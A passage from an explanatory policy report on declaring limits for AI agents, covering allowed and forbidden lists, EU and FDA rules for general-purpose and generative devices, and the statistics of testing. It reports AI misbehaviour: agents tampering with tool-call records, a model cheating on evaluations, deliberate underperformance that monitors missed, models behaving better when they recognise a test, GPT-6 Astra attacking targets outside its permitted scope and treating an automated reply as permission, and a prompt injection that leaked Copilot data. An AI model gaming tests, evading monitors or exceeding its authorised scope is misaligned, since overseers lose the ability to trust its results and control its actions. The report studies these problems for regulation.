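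The entry for people is the weakest in the table. The agent can reach only three clerks, in notes of 200 characters, and an inspector can read every note. But "Supplier has changed banks, please pay the new account on the invoice" would fit, and a clerk might believe it and send money where the agent can't. Some of The Future Society's participants objected to access limits in general because a capable model might persuade people to do what it cannot do itself. A declaration can restrict whom an agent contacts and how much it writes, but nobody has a comparable measure of how persuasive the agent is.

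### The records an inspector needs

A precise limit is of little use if the records lack the facts needed to check it. Hua and colleagues ran their checker on three sets of test tasks for agents. It caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. They then changed the software around some of the agents to record facts such as the user's consent as structured entries instead of leaving them in the conversation, and the figure rose to 79.8%. The gain came from customer-service tasks, where the share of violating runs caught rose from 16–19% to 58–63%. The checker also raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs. These figures are approximate because, for two of the three sets, a majority vote of three language models decided which runs contained violations.

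The agent must also be unable to edit the records. Hua and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

### Allowed lists and forbidden lists

Every entry for the invoice agent lists what it may do, and the software refuses anything else. Many proposals for AI rules instead list what is forbidden. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, lists nine things that AI systems must not do, including copying themselves, breaking into computers, helping people build weapons of mass destruction and defaming real people.

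An allowed list blocks useful work when its writer fails to foresee something the agent will need. In one of Hua and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request, but the checker reported a violation because the address was not on the approved list. With a forbidden list, any harm the writer fails to foresee gets through without an alarm. The checker caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one set of tests, but its rules there could name the exact phishing link the attackers used, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

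A list of prohibitions suits general-purpose models because nobody has to list their uses, but its entries still have to be checkable. The World Economic Forum's contributors want each prohibition to be well-defined, measurable, obviously justified and universal, and they admit that some of their own don't meet these criteria. For instance, whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows and intends.

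The two can also work together. "Never change a supplier's bank details" adds nothing to the invoice agent's declaration today, because none of its five tools can change them. If the company later gives the agent a tool for updating supplier records, the prohibition will still apply.

### Limits on actions and limits on effects

A declaration can limit an agent's actions ("drafts no payment above €10,000") or their effects ("causes the company no loss above €10,000"). A limit on effects is closer to what the company cares about, but the size of a loss also depends on the clerks, the bank and the supplier, and it may not be known for months. An agent could also cause a loss while respecting every limit on its actions. For example, if it referred all 70 invoices to the clerks every day, they might fall behind, and an unpaid supplier might stop delivering timber.

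Limits on actions are easier to check but harder to choose well. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an automated car: it is easy to say that the car must not crash, but very hard to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. Their contracts therefore state conditions that must stay true in the records, such as total commitments of at most €2,000, and let the agent choose the size and order of its payments. The invoice agent's limit on total drafts against an order is a condition of this type, and it catches a duplicate invoice without a separate rule.

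Some conditions need judgement. The holiday contract requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the two parties agree beforehand on a particular AI model and prompt whose rating they will treat as correct. An inspector can then verify that this judge gave the hotel a 7, but that does not show that the hotel is good or that an agent could not find photographs that mislead the judge. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also proposes AI judges for contracts between agents, because a simple program can check a limit on computing power but cannot assess a complex piece of work.

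### "Cannot exceed" covers every possible run

The proposed rule would require the developer to show that the invoice agent cannot exceed its limits in any run the system could produce. A log can show only that the agent did not exceed them last Tuesday. Let a run r be one working day of the agent, including all its copies, and let R be the set of all possible runs. R contains a run for every invoice that anyone might send, including those that a fraudster designs to confuse the model, and for every response the model might give. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to several different runs.

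For each limit i, let mᵢ(r) be the quantity that the limit concerns, at its highest point in run r, and let Lᵢ be the declared maximum. The claim is then:

for every run r in R and every limit i, mᵢ(r) ≤ Lᵢ

For the cap on payments, m is the largest draft in the run and L is €10,000. Rules based on lists fit the same formula. For the rule about bank accounts, m is the number of drafts to accounts not on file, and L is 0.

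A single run that breaks a limit disproves the claim, but a year without a breach confirms it for only about 250 of the runs it covers. Song's sample contract requires an agent to obey its safety rules in all of k repeated trials. That standard is strict, but it still covers only k runs.

A company can make the claim without knowing R. Let R* be the set of runs that any model at all could produce behind the same software. R* contains R, so a limit that holds throughout R* also holds for the actual agent. The €10,000 cap holds throughout R*, provided the software works, because the software rejects larger drafts whichever model requests them. Ciliberto and colleagues claim this type of guarantee for their contracts, on the assumption that their descriptions of the tools are accurate. The approach does not work for a requirement that the agent copy every invoice total correctly, since some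 possible model would get a total wrong. For that requirement, the company would have to show something about the particular model it uses.

### Bans defined by outcome

Precise limits also affect when a law can be enforced. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, argues that a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction would be unenforceable. If a rule defines the offence by its outcome, it applies only after that outcome has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

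Courts cope with vague definitions in ordinary criminal law, but the lawyer points out that society survives their mistakes and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing the limits. A ban on AI would probably look more like the EU's AI Act, which prohibits selling and using certain systems but not building them, and relies mainly on fines. Companies would treat such a ban like tax law and go as close to the limit as they could. The lawyer would instead prohibit the abilities that make a catastrophe possible, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault or intent) for crossing a stated threshold. Suggested examples include autonomous replication and the ability to acquire resources at scale.

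A declaration of bounds is modeled on nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is looser than the post implies, because the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the first two figures to plan its inspections and the third comes from a voluntary arrangement on exports. Still, inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the nearest equivalents for AI are tests with numerical results. *Safety Standards*, a proposed framework for AI regulation, suggests measuring how much money a system can extract from an average American in 30 minutes.

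Commenters on the lawyer's post objected that most proposed bans already use measurable limits. One cited the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes limiting ownership to eight top-end AI chips. The lawyer conceded that the claim had been too broad and applied mainly to the way campaigners talk. Another commenter preferred to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a perfect threshold could take longer than the time available.

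A third commenter warned that a precise threshold can still restrict the wrong things. The 1994 US assault weapons ban listed specific models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds, but the commenter argued that many of the listed features concerned appearance and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter wanted a list of prohibited activities plus a general clause covering any new route to superintelligence. The lawyer replied that company lawyers would look for loopholes in whatever text was signed.

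The argument also depends on who has the burden of proof. "Could lead to extinction" describes what a system can do now, so a regulator could in principle act before any harm occurs. If the state has to prove the danger, vague wording makes the ban nearly impossible to enforce. If the developer has to disprove it, as under ControlAI's proposal, the same wording would let a regulator refuse almost any capable system.

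A declaration avoids both problems for the limits it contains. If the invoice agent drafts a payment of €10,001, it immediately breaks its €10,000 limit, whether or not anyone loses money. But the company chose that limit itself. A €10 million cap would be just as easy to check and would protect almost nobody, so a regulator would also have to judge the numbers, as with reactors.

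## Why general-purpose models resist an advance list of tasks and inputs

The furniture manufacturer could write its declaration because it knew the job before it built the agent. The AI company that trained the underlying model would struggle to list tasks and inputs in a declaration of its own, because it rents the model to thousands of customers who choose what to use it for.

### The task arrives in the prompt

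In ordinary software, programmers write the task into the code and users supply the data. A payroll program calculates wages, whatever numbers a clerk types in. A language model gets its task and its data together, as text. One user can type "translate this letter" and another "find the weakest clause in this contract", though the developer wrote no separate code for either task.

Users can also teach a model a task in the prompt, by explanation or example, without changing the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's researchers described it in their 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. In one test, they invented words, defined them, and asked GPT-3 to use them in a sentence. Told that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". Nobody could have listed that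 word in advance, and nobody can list the filing codes that future customers will explain to a model in their prompts.

Newer models can work out a task without any explanation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels in its better setup. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and which moves to make next. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, so the result does not show that Astra could learn any job. It does show that a list of the tasks a developer had in mind would leave out things the model can learn on the spot.

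### Text from outside can set the task

A declared input of "text and images up to a certain length" would exclude as little as the airline's "typed messages from customers". If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of only 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Engineers also cannot group prompts into bands, as they could with temperature readings, because adding one sentence can completely change what a model does.

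Combining task and data in one stream of text also creates a security problem called prompt injection, in which text that a model should only read acts as an instruction. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

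Anyone who can write into a model's inputs may be able to change its task. Developers train models to ignore instructions from such sources. This training makes attacks fail more often, but no one has shown that it stops them all, so the invoice agent still needs its limit on bank accounts.

### Developers discover abilities after training

Developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, train it further to be helpful, and then test it to find out what it can do, rather than adding its abilities one at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) points out that the training data are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them.

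Arithmetic was one such discovery. After a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's tests and about 80% of three-digit ones. A version less than a tenth of the size, trained the same way, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so the model was probably not repeating memorized answers.

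People also find new abilities in models that are already on sale. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, and the accuracy of one of OpenAI's commercial models on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A declaration based on the first score would have greatly understated what the same, unaltered model could do.

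Some researchers think such surprises are partly an illusion. A group at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improve smoothly if testers give partial credit. That would make scores easier to forecast, but a developer would still have to think of testing a particular ability, such as arithmetic. Tests also may not reliably bring out abilities that a model does not readily display.

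### The same model does more in a better scaffold

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much a scaffold matters, in this case the testers' scaffold, or harness. On the same day in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

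The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The gap between them remains when the effort is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra with effort set to "none" in the second harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the first by 34 points. In the Standard harness, the model did worse with low effort than with none, so a setting's effect would be hard to predict without trying it. The better harness was also cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

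OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the same two features in use with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

One reading is that the Standard harness makes a model forget, and that the other harness merely lets it use an ability it already had. For a limit on capability, the explanation makes no difference. Let S be the set of all scaffolds that anyone could build around a model M. A ceiling on M's capability has to be at least

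C(M) = the highest value of score(M, s) for any scaffold s in S

A test in one scaffold gives a lower bound on C(M), but a ceiling requires an upper bound. S also includes scaffolds that nobody has written yet. An honest tester with only the Standard harness might have told a regulator that Astra solves under two-thirds of the games.

Capable models can also add to their own scaffolds. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to leave the sandbox, but a list of the tools available at the start would have been incomplete by the end.

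### The EU's rules for models without a purpose

The European Commission ran into this problem while its AI Act was still a draft. Its April 2021 proposal relied on each system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk because of that purpose, and its provider must assess the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

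This works for a program that sorts CVs, but a general-purpose model could also sort CVs, among thousands of other things, even if nobody sold it for that purpose. The Commission's proposal had no rules for such a model. In December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the EU's governments agreed on a position that would have extended the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

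The final Act of 2024 instead added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It defines them by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Providers must document the tasks they intend a model to perform, its types of input and output, and the uses they allow, but they do not have to show that the model can do nothing else. Providers of the most capable models must also, among other things, test for dangerous abilities and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

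Inspectors can check that figure much more easily than they can check a purpose. But it determines only who has the extra duties and doesn't limit what a model may do. The Act still regulates systems by their intended purpose. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as hiring, legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

### American regulators and generative medical devices

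The FDA has tried to keep its existing approach, which is to review medical devices, including software, for an intended use that the manufacturer states, and to set requirements according to the risk of that use. MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, reported that by September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images.

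In its 2024 paper for a committee of outside advisers, the FDA wrote that uncertainty about what a generative device will produce can lead to "difficulty in confirming the bounds of a device's intended use". One of its examples is a tool that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the tool invents a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, it is diagnosing rather than summarising. Another example is an app that looks up reported interactions between herbs and drugs. The FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against such an app because the risk is low. A generative version with the same stated purpose might suggest a different combination, which would be treatment advice.

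The FDA also expected trouble with its most common form of review, 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A generative device may well fail that comparison even if its intended use is the same, because the technology raises different questions about safety.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee said at its November 2024 meeting that it wanted manufacturers to describe specific use cases in detail, along with the place of care, the role of any human supervisor, and the constraints on inputs and outputs. These descriptions resemble a declaration of bounds, but the committee did not ask manufacturers to show that a device could never operate outside its use cases. It also wanted error and hallucination rates (how often the device makes things up), and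 it recommended monitoring after sale, particularly where the manufacturer knows little about a third-party model it uses.

At a second meeting, in November 2025, the committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA then asked about three successive extensions. The FDA's minutes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), record that the committee considered all three much riskier than the original. In the first, the manufacturer would sell the chatbot without a prescription to people with a diagnosis. In the second, the chatbot would diagnose depression itself, which would mean ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal intent. The committee judged that AI systems could not yet do this reliably. In the third, which was the riskiest, the chatbot would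 diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness.

The committee also worried that a device could drift from its declared use without any decision by the manufacturer. The committee's suggestions, summarized in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), include checks after sale that the product's function has not shifted, labels that state its limitations, and automatic reminders to patients of what it is for. Labels and reminders rely on patients to heed them, much as Tesla's manual relied on drivers.

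At the meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team built a therapy chatbot and tested it in a randomised trial, warned against rules tied to a single diagnosis because many patients have several conditions at once. A chatbot declared for "depression only" would have to turn away a depressed patient who wanted to talk about panic attacks, or go beyond its declared use.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that moves further from fixed lists. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the agency doubts whether manufacturers can exhaustively test a generative device's inputs and outputs. The agency is considering an assessment modelled on how hospitals and licensing boards evaluate doctors. The device would first take tests of clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and communication, and the manufacturer would then confirm its performance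 in realistic clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this second stage does not have to be a full clinical trial and could, for example, use past patients' records. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

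The absence of authorised generative devices is only limited evidence that the standard is impossible to meet, because many companies have not tried. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling only administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. A rule based on declared purpose gives companies an incentive to declare a modest one.

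### Declaring limits for each deployed system

The most practical way around these obstacles is to require a declaration for each system built on the model, not for the model itself. The company that deploys a system chooses its scaffold, tools and sources of input, so it can describe and restrict them, as the airline did. Both regulators lean towards this approach. The FDA's discussion paper, as Covington summarises it, would have the manufacturer evaluate the finished device and not the foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products).

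But a declaration for the airline's chatbot leaves the model's other possible uses unregulated. The model's developer runs it in training and testing before any customer sees it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can build another scaffold around them. The deploying company also depends on a supplier it cannot inspect. The FDA is considering voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could cite. It has also asked how device makers would detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. An update by the supplier could invalidate the evidence behind a declaration even if the deploying company had not changed the declaration.

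Some deployed systems are also general by design. ChatGPT is a finished product, like the invoice agent, but its customers pay for it because it will attempt almost any task.

### Declaring broad classes of task

The developer of a general-purpose model could declare classes of task, such as "writing, programming and answering questions". This would keep the product legal and give regulators something to test. The FDA's idea of assessing devices the way clinicians are assessed is probably the best version of this, since a doctor's licence does not list the patients the doctor will see or the questions those patients will ask.

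A licensing exam can show that a doctor is competent at a sample of medical tasks, but not that the doctor can do nothing else. Nobody expects it to, because doctors are also subject to criminal law and supervision by colleagues. A developer who declares broad classes likewise gives up the claim that the system cannot exceed its bounds, at least for tasks. A class can also be too broad to exclude dangerous uses, since "answering questions about chemistry" includes both helping with homework and explaining how to make a nerve agent.

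### Declaring only what is excluded

The last option is to permit everything except a list of exclusions, as AI companies already do in their usage policies and as the EU's governments proposed in their 2022 draft. Any such list omits harms that its authors did not foresee.

An exclusion may exist only in writing, and users may ignore it. At the 2025 FDA meeting, researchers warned that people widely use general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support, although no regulator has reviewed them for it. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using them this way. A company could sincerely write "not for therapy" in its terms and still have many customers who use its chatbot for that.

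If the developer must instead show that the model lacks the excluded abilities, it has a shorter list to work through, perhaps ten abilities rather than every possible task. But for each one, it would have to show that the ability could not be drawn out by any prompt, any document containing hidden instructions, or any scaffold that someone might build later.

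## What testing can show about a limit

Developers usually try to support a declared limit by running the system many times and counting the breaches. A test with no breaches cannot prove that the system will never exceed the limit, but a short calculation gives the highest breach rate that remains plausible.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose that a system breaches its limit with probability p on each run, and that the result of one run does not affect the chance of a breach in another. The probability of n runs without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible rate after a clean test, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

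(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true breach rate were above 3/n, a series of n tests would finish without a breach less than one time in twenty. After 300 clean runs, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs.

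Some of the furniture manufacturer's limits need no such test, since the software around its invoice agent rejects a draft of €10,001 whichever model submits it. But the company might also declare that the agent's notes will never urge the clerks to pay a bank account that is not on file. No simple program can check this reliably, so the evidence has to come from the agent's behaviour. The agent handles 70 invoices a day, or about 17,500 in a year of 250 working days. A year without a bad note would support a claim that such notes occur on no more than about one in 5,800 invoices.

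The company could also send test invoices through a simulated copy. The declared cap of €50 a day in model fees allows about €0.71 per invoice, a rough upper estimate of the cost.

| Claimed maximum rate of bad notes | Clean runs needed | Time at 70 invoices a day | Model fees in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 working days | €2,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 17 years | €210,000 |
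| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 171 years | €2.1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 171,000 years | €2.1 billion |

At a rate of one in a million, this company would see a bad note about once in 57 years. If 10,000 similar companies used the same agent, they would see about 175 a year in total. The rate a regulator should demand therefore depends on both how widely the system is used and how much damage each breach does.

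If one bad note turns up during the test, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4.7 million runs to make the same claim. It would probably fix the agent instead, but strictly it would then have to start counting again, because the repaired agent is a different system.

Whoever judges the notes will also make mistakes. If a checker catches a share d of the breaches, the bound becomes 3/(d·n). Hua and colleagues' improved checker caught about 80%, and at that rate the company would need 3.75 million runs for a bound of one in a million. With the checker's 7% false alarm rate, people would also have to read about 260,000 false alarms.

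### Aviation's one-in-a-billion targets

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that aircraft need. The usual target for life-critical systems was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets the strictest target, one in a billion over ten hours, fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

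Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the rate at which programs improve as developers fix the faults they find, using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, six stages of debugging cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

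Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A developer who has three AI models check one another faces the same problem, which may be worse if the models were trained on much the same text.

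They found one exception, which matters for AI. A system is much easier to assess if it receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per input in testing, the million-year test shrinks to about 16 months. This does not help with flight controls, which read their sensors ten or more times a second, but an office agent that handles 70 invoices a day fits fairly well. That is why the company could carry out the testing in the third row of the table. Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This applies to the agent too.

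Later work on software reliability reached similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

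### Why the calculation flatters AI

The 3/n rule assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the system will meet, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of automated prompt injections in outside content, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 330 attempts, which a fraudster could send by email for almost nothing. That is still a large improvement over the earlier rate, at which about 18 attempts would be enough.

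The real number could be lower for an attacker who learns from each failure, or higher for one who keeps repeating the same trick. OpenAI accounts for persistent attackers in some of its tests of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to give help it should refuse. Attackers can adapt over several turns, and the model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A regulator would learn more from this score than from an average over single attempts.

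The rule also assumes independent runs. Suppose the company reaches three million by putting 1,000 invoices through its agent 3,000 times each. When runs come in groups of m with correlation ρ within each group, a standard approximation is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the three million runs are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones, so the company can claim a rate of only about one in 670. More runs on the same invoices would hardly help, because the uncertainty is about the invoices that nobody tried.

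Finally, the breach rate has to stay constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. For the invoice agent, a new supplier, a redesigned invoice or an update to the rented model could suddenly change the rate. A week after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

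### When a model fails a test of its abilities

Testers check a limit on capability by trying to make the model exceed it. The result depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do, and weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI did not deliberately include a route for attackers, and it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

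The results depended heavily on the time allowed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who stopped every run after 40 hours would have counted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. Earlier work by AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

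AISI stressed that the Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities, and that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore show only what it could not do in that setup, and a safety case might need stronger evidence of inability. Other features of the test made the models look more capable. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

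A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do so, the company's monitors did not detect it. Those monitors therefore cannot rule out that Astra underperforms without being told to, though the result does not show that it does.

### One model with three scores

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated in more of its attempts than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

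| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If a law allowed only models with a horizon below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the first scoring rule and fail under the other two. Even the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate extends past 24 hours.

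There are reasonable arguments for each scoring rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so scoring the attempt as a failure seems fair if the question is how much useful work the model can do. A regulator who wants to know whether the model will stay inside a boundary should care about the cheating itself. Cheating extends well beyond one model. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

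METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores. This is reasonable evidence, but the scores came from OpenAI, the company being assessed. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

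### Models that recognise a test

Testers hope that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed that it thought it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one of OpenAI's training runs. They also found that models broke the rules less often when they believed they were being tested.

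The effect on the 3/n rule is easy to calculate in the worst case. If a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining runs tell the tester anything, and the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / ((1 − a)·n)

If the model recognised 20.6% of its tests, the company would need about 3.8 million clean runs instead of three million to claim a failure rate of at most one in a million. That increase is tolerable, but at 99% the company would need 300 million runs, and if the model recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough. The model's written reasoning gives only a lower estimate of the share it recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

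### Measured breaches of authorised scope

The clearest measurements of a system going beyond a stated limit come from AISI. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated hacking exercises with a list of permitted targets. The scenario made it look as though earlier attempts had failed and the model had internet access by accident. The researchers counted how often the model tried a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in outside software that the target depends on. Nothing in the simulation could reach a real system.

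The study used 100 scenarios with five runs each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never completed one. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

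In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. An explicit list of what is allowed evidently changes behaviour, and a declaration of bounds would contain such a list. But the remaining attack rate is about 8%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. A written limit would still need some means of enforcement besides the model's compliance.

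In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A developer who declares that a system "acts only with permission" would need to define who can give that permission.

These rates do not predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's classifiers (programs that detect and block hacking) and written scenarios likely to produce the behaviour. Astra also noticed flaws in the simulation and sometimes cited them to justify an attack. So awareness of a test may have raised its breach rate here, whereas it lowered the rate in the Apollo and OpenAI study. But Astra also attacked targets that its own reasoning had described as probably real.

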